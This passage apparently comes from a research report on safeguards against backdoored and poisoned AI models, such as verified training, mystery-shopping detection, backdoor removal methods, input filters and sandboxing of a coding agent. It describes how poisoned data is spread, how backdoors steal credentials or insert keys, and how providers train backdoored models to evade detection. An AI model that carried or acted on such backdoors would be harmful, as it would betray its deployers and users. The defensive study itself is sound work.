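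None of these live tests included a backdoor. In the full design, the auditor confirms that each batch came from the client's dataset. The prototype omits this check, which is the one most relevant to added poisoned data. The audit can stop a contractor from secretly substituting a different base model, but if the software company picks a base model that already has a backdoor, honest fine-tuning of that model will still pass.

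In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to a model's first and largest stage of training. Their company, Gensyn, published the data, code, regular checkpoints and a hash for each step. Its software performs every operation in a fixed order, so people can repeat any step on several kinds of ordinary hardware, including Apple computers, and get exactly the same numbers.

A single H100 graphics chip would need about 2.4 years to repeat the entire run at the speed reported for one server by Donaghy and colleagues. They therefore propose that many independent auditors each check some of the steps.

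The number of steps the auditors must check depends on how an attacker spreads the poisoned documents. If an attacker spread 250 undeclared documents, the number that worked for Souly and colleagues, across OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps with no more than one per step, checking about 1,000 random steps would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. But all 250 documents would fit into a single step, and the auditors would then need to check 95% of the run for the same chance. Whether a model could learn a backdoor from one step is a separate question.

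### Attested hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that even the computer's operator can't read or alter. When a program starts there, the hardware computes a hash-like measurement of the loaded software and signs that measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that extend this protection from the main processor to the graphics chips.

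The client needs reports from both the graphics chip and the main processor. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the report from an NVIDIA graphics chip shows that the chip is genuine and identifies its firmware and driver. The main processor's report contains a measurement of the protected machine's software, which can include the training program. The client can compare this measurement with that of the program it agreed to.

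Attestation stops a contractor or intruder from running training code other than the agreed program, as long as the hardware's protections hold. But the measurement covers only what the machine loaded at launch. If the program later reads a poisoned dataset from disk, the report will look the same, unless the program checks the dataset against a known hash. Attestation also doesn't help if the agreed program contains the attack.

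Much of the available hardware protects only the main processor. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) calls full-scale training inside such a protected environment often impractical, especially for large models. It proposes letting an ordinary graphics chip do the heavy calculations while the protected processor repeats some of them. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the whole attestation check takes about 1.2 seconds, but this doesn't show how much the protection would slow down a training run.

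### Cryptographic proof of training

A trainer can also prove mathematically that it followed the agreed procedure, without showing anyone the data or weights. It first commits to both, so it can't change them later. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the client that the committed data and the stated algorithm produced the committed model, but reveals nothing else. This stops a trainer from deviating from the procedure, and the client doesn't have to trust special hardware or repeat any training.

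Proving how a model was trained takes a lot of computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes training as much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model, because training is long and often random, and each step depends on the last. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that Kaizen, an earlier system, needs 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image classifier. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 102 days. Liu and Sharma cite a faster system that takes less than a second per update for a network of about the same size, but language models in production are hundreds or thousands of times larger.

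| Evidence about training | Largest model tested (parameters) | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record (Liu and Sharma) | 2.02 billion | Training up to 19% slower, with up to 11% more memory |
| Partial re-run of fine-tuning (Xia and colleagues) | 14 billion for exact repetition, 7 billion for an audit | Training 13–50% slower at 7 billion, plus the audit |
| Repeatable first-stage training (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.61 billion | Training about 5 times slower |
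| Cryptographic proof (Kaizen, in Liang and colleagues) | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per step |

Liang and colleagues' own system proves only a finished model's score on a test. It handles models of up to 13 billion parameters, with an estimated proving time of 131 seconds. The trainer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test texts, then proves the model's score on them. This stops the trainer from tailoring the model to the test or submitting a different one. Like any benchmark score, though, the result is little evidence of whether the model has a backdoor.

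### Certified randomness and divided work

Even a complete proof of training isn't enough if the trainer picks the random numbers, because the trainer can hide a backdoor in them, as in the random-features attack by Goldwasser and colleagues. Their 2022 paper therefore concludes that the randomness needs its own guarantee. The client could supply the random numbers, the trainer could prove that it sampled them honestly, or several servers could generate them together.

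The third option works even if most of the servers are dishonest. Each server i picks a secret number rᵢ between 0 and q − 1 and publishes a commitment to it. Once all the commitments are public, the servers reveal their numbers and use

r = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) mod q.

If at least one server chose its number at random, r is random too, because the other servers had to commit to their numbers before seeing that one. The servers also need a rule for when one of them doesn't reveal its number. Otherwise, a dishonest server could avoid an unfavorable result by withholding its number to force a new draw.

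In OPEN-1B, a published seed determines all the random numbers. A trainer could still try many seeds and keep a favourable one, but couldn't freely write a hidden pattern into the numbers. Taking the seed from a jointly run public source would also stop the trainer from choosing among seeds.

The data needs a similar guarantee, because a proof that a trainer used a certain dataset doesn't show that the dataset is clean. Goldwasser and colleagues also point out that verified training suits a client who only needs computing power. A client who is also paying for expertise may not know which data and algorithm to specify.

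A client could also have two competing contractors run the same repeatable training and compare hashes of their final models. If the hashes differ, the contractors compare hashes from the halfway point, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. For a run as long as OPEN-1B's, about 17 comparisons would isolate one step, which the client could repeat to see who cheated. Verde, a 2025 system whose repeatable operations Donaghy and colleagues use, applies this method to machine learning. The method roughly doubles the cost of training and fails if the contractors collude.

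### Testing a training provider by mystery shopping

An outsider could also test a provider without its cooperation. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical consumer protection authority that poses as a customer. It gives a training service a dataset and a recipe, then checks whether the returned model has a backdoor.

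Berta and colleagues look for semantic backdoors, whose triggers are ordinary things rather than a fixed patch. In one example, a classifier for animals and vehicles also learned to label pictures of fruit and vegetables as "horse". Detectors that search for a small patch can't find this kind of trigger.

Because the authority supplies the data and knows the recipe, it can train its own reference models. Berta and colleagues trained 14 clean ones, which differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data, and 14 poisoned ones, each with a different kind of image added to one class. They then compared models as follows:

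1. They ran two models on the same images. For each image, they measured the angle between the two lists of scores that the models gave to the possible answers.
2. They used the standard deviation of these measurements across all the images as the distance between the models.
3. They gave each suspect model a score equal to its median distance from the clean reference models.
4. They flagged the model if its score exceeded a threshold, which they set to separate the clean and poisoned reference models as well as possible.

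To test the method, they treated each of the 28 models in turn as the suspect and the other 27 as the reference pool. The table shows how many of the 28 each approach classified correctly. Guessing would get about 14 right. The first two columns show results for their method with ordinary test images and with images generated from the suspect model to resemble possible triggers. ModelDiff is a distance measure from research on stolen models, and K-Arm is a trigger-inversion detector.

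| Dataset and training | Test images | Generated images | ModelDiff | K-Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 26 | 26 | 25 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10, mild adversarial | 28 | 26 | 28 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10, strong adversarial | 28 | 26 | 26 | 13 |
| Imagenette, ordinary | 26 | 25 | 18 | 14 |
| Imagenette, mild adversarial | 28 | 26 | 25 | 14 |
| Imagenette, strong adversarial | 26 | 26 | 23 | 14 |

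Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The method generally worked better when the authority asked for adversarial training, so Berta and colleagues recommend requesting it.

These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Berta and colleagues chose their distance measure after comparing many alternatives on some of the same models. Performance also varied on other datasets. With ordinary test images, the method would have classified only about three-quarters of the face-recognition models correctly.

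Berta and colleagues then considered a provider that knows the detection method and trains its backdoored model to resemble a clean one. They tested the method on 25 clean and 25 poisoned models, with 15 of the poisoned ones trained this way. Using the generated images and a pool of 180 reference models, the method classified 43 of the 50 correctly, compared with 37 using ordinary test images. With the generated images, a pool of 28 reference models did almost as well. They acknowledge that a better evasion method may exist.

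Building the pool costs about 100 times as much as training one model, partly because adversarial training is expensive. The authority only has to build it once and can reuse it to check other providers for as long as the task remains secret. An ordinary customer would gain little from building a pool, because anyone who has trained 14 clean models can deploy one of them instead of the provider's.

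The cost might be manageable for fine-tuning a language model. ProjectDiscovery spent about $8 on its 7-billion-parameter model, and 100 times that is $800. But Berta and colleagues tested only image classifiers with at most about 36 million parameters, so their results don't show that their distance measure would work on a coding assistant.

Mystery shopping could catch a provider that backdoors many customers' models. It would miss a provider that targets one bank and treats everyone else honestly, or one that recognises the test. It can also wrongly flag a provider that cut costs by training for less time than agreed, although a customer would want to know about that. It can't test a service that trains on its own private data, because the authority can't build a matching pool.

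### Poisoned data that an honest trainer used

None of these safeguards stops poisoned data that an honest trainer used unknowingly. The publisher would sign the model in good faith, the record would list the poisoned batch correctly, and every repeated training step would match. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude harmful data that a provider has honestly recorded. Mystery shopping would also fail if the client's own dataset were poisoned, because the "clean" reference models would learn the same backdoor and the delivered model would look normal beside them.

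Publishing the training data gives outsiders a chance to find poisoned text, but they would have to recognise it. For OPEN-1B, they would be searching a dataset large enough to supply 400 billion tokens of training text.

Records become more useful after someone finds a poisoned document. If a security researcher discovered that an attacker had altered a web page, the software company could ask its supplier whether that version of the page was in the training data. With a record like the one Liu and Sharma propose, the supplier could give an answer the company could check. Every other developer using a model with such a record could ask the same question without first working out the trigger.

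## Safeguards that remove or contain a backdoor

A company may be unable to verify how its model was trained, or an honest supplier may have trained the model on poisoned data. In either case, the company can still try to remove any backdoor and limit the harm it would do. Removal targets the argument's fourth premise, that the backdoor survives later training. Filtering the model's inputs makes it harder for a trigger to reach the model (the fifth premise), and restricting the model's permissions reduces the consequences (the sixth). Many of these measures work even if no scan has found a backdoor.

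### Removing backdoors from classifiers

The simplest method for removing a backdoor is to fine-tune the model on clean data. *Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) explains why this often has little effect. Training changes a model's weights to correct its errors, and a well-trained backdoored model makes few errors on clean data, so fine-tuning hardly changes the weights and the backdoor remains.

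Fine-pruning deletes the neurons that contribute least to the ordinary task, since the backdoor may depend on them, and then fine-tunes what is left. Neural attention distillation fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on clean data, then trains the original to match how the copy's internal layers respond to clean inputs.

Selective Amnesia (SEAM), the method Zhu and colleagues propose, makes the model forget nearly everything before it relearns its job:

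1. The defender gives a small set of clean examples random wrong labels and trains the model on them until its accuracy collapses. For a classifier with ten categories, this step stops once accuracy falls below 20%.
2. The defender then trains the model on correctly labelled clean examples until its ordinary accuracy returns.

The wrong labels mostly disrupt the layers near the output. The earlier layers still extract useful features, so the model quickly relearns its ordinary task from clean examples, but it doesn't relearn the trigger because those examples don't contain it.

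Zhu and colleagues score methods by the gap between a model's accuracy on its ordinary task and its attack success rate. Using clean data equal to 0.1% of the original training set, SEAM scored around 90% in under a minute. Fine-pruning, neural attention distillation and a trigger-inversion method took about an hour and scored between 50% and just over 70%. On some image datasets, SEAM's second step used more clean data, about 10% of the training set.

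The clean data has to resemble the inputs the model will handle, which is a reasonable requirement for a road-sign classifier. The software company would struggle to apply SEAM to its coding assistant, though, because a language model that had forgotten nearly everything would need far more data than the company's own code to recover.

### TrojAI's mitigation rounds

In its second phase, the TrojAI programme asked teams to repair models as well as detect backdoors. Reese and colleagues describe how NIST handed over clean and backdoored models without labels, took back the repaired versions, and tested them on clean and triggered inputs that the teams had not seen. It scored each repair by its fidelity:

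fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before,

where ASR is the attack success rate. Suppose a repair cut the coding assistant's attack success rate from 95% to 5% and the share of programming tasks it solved from 80% to 76%. Its fidelity would be 0.947 × 0.95, or about 0.90. For clean models the first factor is always 1, so a method that changes nothing gets full marks on them.

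The table shows three results from a 2024 round on image classifiers.

| Method | Attack success rate afterwards | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| SRI's filter, rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| SRI's filter, correcting the model's internal activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

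Pruning did the most damage to models without a backdoor, which matters to a company that prunes as a precaution. The other two entries, both from the research institute SRI, left the backdoor in place. They used a second network to monitor the classifier's internal activity on each input, compare it with the activity on 300 reference images, and either refuse the input or correct the activity. (Reese and colleagues report the correcting version's fidelity as 0.94 in their text but 0.97 in their table.) SRI trained this network on 288 classifiers, half of them backdoored, a collection that a developer with one downloaded model doesn't have.

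The teams did much worse on language models. The entry with the highest fidelity, 0.52, still left an average attack success rate of 66%. The entry that cut the rate the most, to about 40%, produced models that scored only 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing among the four answer choices. The team that included SEAM's developers left the rate at about 76%, but the leaderboard does not list methods, so the team may not have used SEAM.

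Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved scientific problem, partly because removal damages normal performance and partly because defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean. NIST could measure what was left of each backdoor because it had the triggers. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can see that the repaired model still works, but can't tell whether the backdoor still works too. Reese and colleagues ask for methods with provable guarantees, but the existing theorems on removal without detection cover only functions much simpler than a language model.

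### Removal from language models

Newer methods do better on language models, especially when the defender knows the trigger. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) planted six backdoors in each of two open-weight 4-billion-parameter models, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. The backdoors made a model insult the user, refuse an ordinary request or insert a secret access key into code. They worked about 99% of the time before removal.

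| Method | Requires the trigger | Attack success rate afterwards (Gemma / Qwen) | Loss of capability (Gemma / Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69% / 65% | none / none |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples with the trigger added | Yes | 29% / 30% | none / none |
| CROW | No | 5% / 63% | 14.8% / 4.5% |
| BD-VAX | No | 38% / 28% | none / none |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 2% / 5% | 0.5% / 0.7% |

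CROW fine-tunes the model while discouraging abrupt changes in its internal activity between consecutive layers. BD-VAX makes new backdoored versions of the model to identify which components backdoors tend to alter, then suppresses those components and fine-tunes the model. The capability column shows the average relative change in scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and, for the code backdoors, programming.

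Individual backdoors varied widely around these averages. Ordinary fine-tuning erased some almost completely and left others almost intact. Adding the trigger to clean examples worked poorly against the code backdoors, which still succeeded 84–92% of the time. The examples were general instructions, so the models probably learned to ignore the trigger in conversation but not in programming tasks. A company that tries this method should use examples from the work the model will do.

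NEEDLE, Kim and colleagues' own method, edits the weights directly. It averages the model's internal activity over triggered responses, does the same for ordinary ones, and takes the difference as a direction b that represents the backdoor. It then replaces the matrix W, through which a layer writes its output, with

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖².

Here u is the part of b at right angles to the directions the model uses when it refuses harmful requests. After the edit, the layer can't write anything along b, and what it writes along the refusal directions stays the same. This protection matters because b overlaps with the refusal directions. In one test on Gemma, deleting b without the protection raised the share of harmful responses by 14 percentage points, compared with about 6 for NEEDLE.

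NEEDLE cut the success rate of all the code backdoors to zero. On Qwen, the best of the other methods left success rates of 74% for one trigger and 33% for the other, but on Gemma at least one other method did nearly as well as NEEDLE. These results come from a preprint by NEEDLE's developers. NEEDLE works only after someone has found the trigger.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) combines scanning for a trigger with removing the backdoor, in models that write by filling in blanks instead of working from left to right. A tool called UNMASK recovers the trigger, and the defender uses that trigger to train a small adapter on 512 ordinary prompts, with the model's own answers as the guide. The average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%, while a score for usefulness went from 3.57 to 3.56.

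### When nobody knows the trigger

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a way to remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this also removes the original backdoor.

The 8-billion-parameter model in this experiment was an agent that could delete files, send emails and transfer money, so this is the removal experiment closest to the coding assistant. In 115 trials, planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the original about 56% of the time. In the rest, the original survived fully or partly, or its trigger began to set off the new backdoor's action instead.

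Training away the second backdoor suppressed most of the original backdoors that had survived the first step. When the training examples continued with the user's task, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases, though the task completion rate also fell by about 4 percentage points. When the examples had the model point out the trigger and decline the malicious action, the success rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 cases. Attackers could make the defence less effective by planting several backdoors at once, since the first step then erased only about 36% of them. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the repaired model's internal activity, so correct behaviour doesn't prove that the training erased it.

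*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) also uses known backdoors against unknown ones. On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, its method left average attack success rates of 2.9–5.9%, and accuracy on clean inputs was 94–95%.

This approach may miss some backdoors. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied eight backdoors in six models, removing one at a time. Removing one often suppressed several others, but two that made the model print a fixed sentence mostly survived unless the researchers targeted them. A credential-stealing backdoor that always issues the same command might survive too. However, Huang and colleagues did remove backdoors with fixed actions, so the evidence is mixed. Bouger and colleagues also planted most of their backdoors together and in the same way, so removing one may have suppressed the others more than it would suppress a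 backdoor planted by someone else.

Even a low remaining success rate may be enough for an attacker who can repeat the trigger. If the trigger works 5% of the time, fifty independent appearances would have a 92% chance of producing at least one flawed function.

### Testing the copy that goes into production

Removing a backdoor changes the model, so earlier test results may no longer apply. For example, CROW's repair of Gemma made backdoor behavior rare but raised the share of harmful responses by about 20 percentage points on average. A company that tested the model before the repair but not after it would have missed that increase. Models also need new tests after they are merged or compressed.

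The company should therefore finish every change before its final tests, run those tests on the same kind of hardware it uses in production, record the file's hash, and deploy only a file that matches it. The main drawback is time, because each later change to the model means repeating the tests. The tests can reveal damage from the repair and confirm that a known trigger no longer works, but they can't rule out an unknown trigger.

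### Filtering the inputs

A filter rejects or alters suspicious inputs before they reach the model. Some TrojAI filters made small changes to clean inputs and recorded how the model's outputs usually shifted. They then rejected any live input whose outputs shifted differently. Others altered every input. One team blurred images because many planted triggers consist of fine detail, but blurring also removes detail that the model may need.

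For text, the equivalent is to paraphrase the input. This might break up a trigger phrase in a comment, but the software company couldn't let a filter freely reword its program code. Paraphrasing also preserves meaning, so triggers that depend on meaning can survive it. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher used a concept as the trigger for the same backdoor in five open-weight models. With such a trigger, "there is nothing to grep for" (grep is a standard text-search tool).

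Filters also block legitimate work. SRI's rejecting filter made the right decision on 90% of images in one test. If it were equally accurate on clean inputs, it would refuse one in ten of them, and few engineers would tolerate that from a coding assistant.

An input filter is most useful once somebody has found the trigger. A company can block a known phrase within minutes, whereas repairing and retesting the model may take days. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore recommend keeping controls that a company can update quickly, such as input filters, output moderation, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight.

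### Limiting what the model can reach

Security engineers often have to run programs they don't fully trust, so they restrict what those programs can reach. One example is the advice on Codex CLI, the coding agent in ProjectDiscovery's demonstration, which responds to a flaw unrelated to model backdoors. Codex automatically trusted configuration files in a project's folder, so an attacker could use those files to run commands.

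Techzine notes that developers' machines often contain source code, cloud access tokens, and SSH keys, which give access to other computers. According to Check Point Research's *openai codex cli command injection vulnerability*, an attacker can use stolen credentials to reach cloud resources, code repositories, and internal networks. eSecurity Planet's *Stealth RCE in Codex Exposes Developer Workflows* recommends isolating the agent or giving it as few privileges as possible, relying less on long-lived secrets, and logging its commands, file changes, and outgoing traffic. These limits apply equally to a backdoored model because they restrict the agent's actions whatever prompted them.

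Suppose the coding assistant has a backdoor that steals credentials. The theft takes five steps, and the company can interrupt it at each one:

1. **The trigger phrase reaches the model in a source file.** An input filter can stop the theft here if someone already knows the phrase or the filter happens to find it suspicious.

2. **The assistant runs a command to look for credentials.** Isolated execution confines the assistant to a container or virtual machine that holds only a copy of the current project, so keys elsewhere on the engineer's computer are out of reach. In return, tasks that need another project or a local database fail until someone grants access.

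3. **The command finds a password or token.** Isolation doesn't help if the project folder itself contains secrets. The company can keep them in a separate service that logs in on the assistant's behalf, so that the assistant never sees them. Engineers then have to rewrite scripts that expect to find a password in a file.

4. **The assistant sends the secret to the attacker.** A firewall outside the assistant's container can block every destination that the company hasn't approved. The assistant then can't consult most websites or install software from unlisted sources. The list has to be short, because a secret could also leave through an approved site that accepts uploads.

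5. **The attacker uses the secret.** Under least privilege, each token permits only what the task requires, such as reading one test database. If it also expires after an hour, the attacker has little time to use it. The assistant can't then do jobs such as releasing software without asking for more access.

Either keeping secrets away from the assistant or blocking its connections to unapproved destinations would probably have stopped the leak that ProjectDiscovery demonstrated. The company should still do both, because the assistant has to read source code to do its job, and only the network block could stop a backdoor from sending that code out.

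Human approval adds a check before irreversible actions, such as deleting data, publishing software or moving money. The person has to see the actual command, since the date-triggered model's replies hid its leaks. If the assistant ran 200 commands a day and each took ten seconds to read, an engineer who had to approve them all would spend 33 minutes a day doing so and would probably soon stop reading them closely. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions reduces the number, but sending out a password is also irreversible and can look like a routine web request.

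### Harm through the model's ordinary output

None of these limits would prevent the original harm in the example, a security hole in a function that an engineer asked for. The assistant can write the insecure code without secrets or a network connection. Once the engineer accepts the function, it leaves the isolated environment by the approved route and runs in the company's product with the product's permissions.

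The company can still review the code, scan it for flaws and restrict the product's own permissions. A scanner that searches for secrets would probably catch an access key like the one in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but it would miss a missing login check because the code contains no secret to find. Careful review takes up much of the time the assistant saves. If the assistant saves 30 minutes on a function and careful review takes 20, the company saves only 10 minutes. It could reserve such reviews for code that handles logins, payments or data from outside, at the risk of missing a flaw elsewhere.

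Permission limits help even less when the model's output is a decision. Even without tools or internet access, a trigger could make the bank's loan-approval model approve an attacker's clients or reject applicants from a particular town. Fixed rules in ordinary software, such as a maximum loan for a given income, would cap the loss on each bad approval, but they would exclude some creditworthy people and wouldn't help those wrongly rejected.

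Staff could also review a random sample of decisions. If they checked 1% and an attacker had manipulated 20 applications, the sample would have about an 18% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewer would then have to notice that something was wrong with it.
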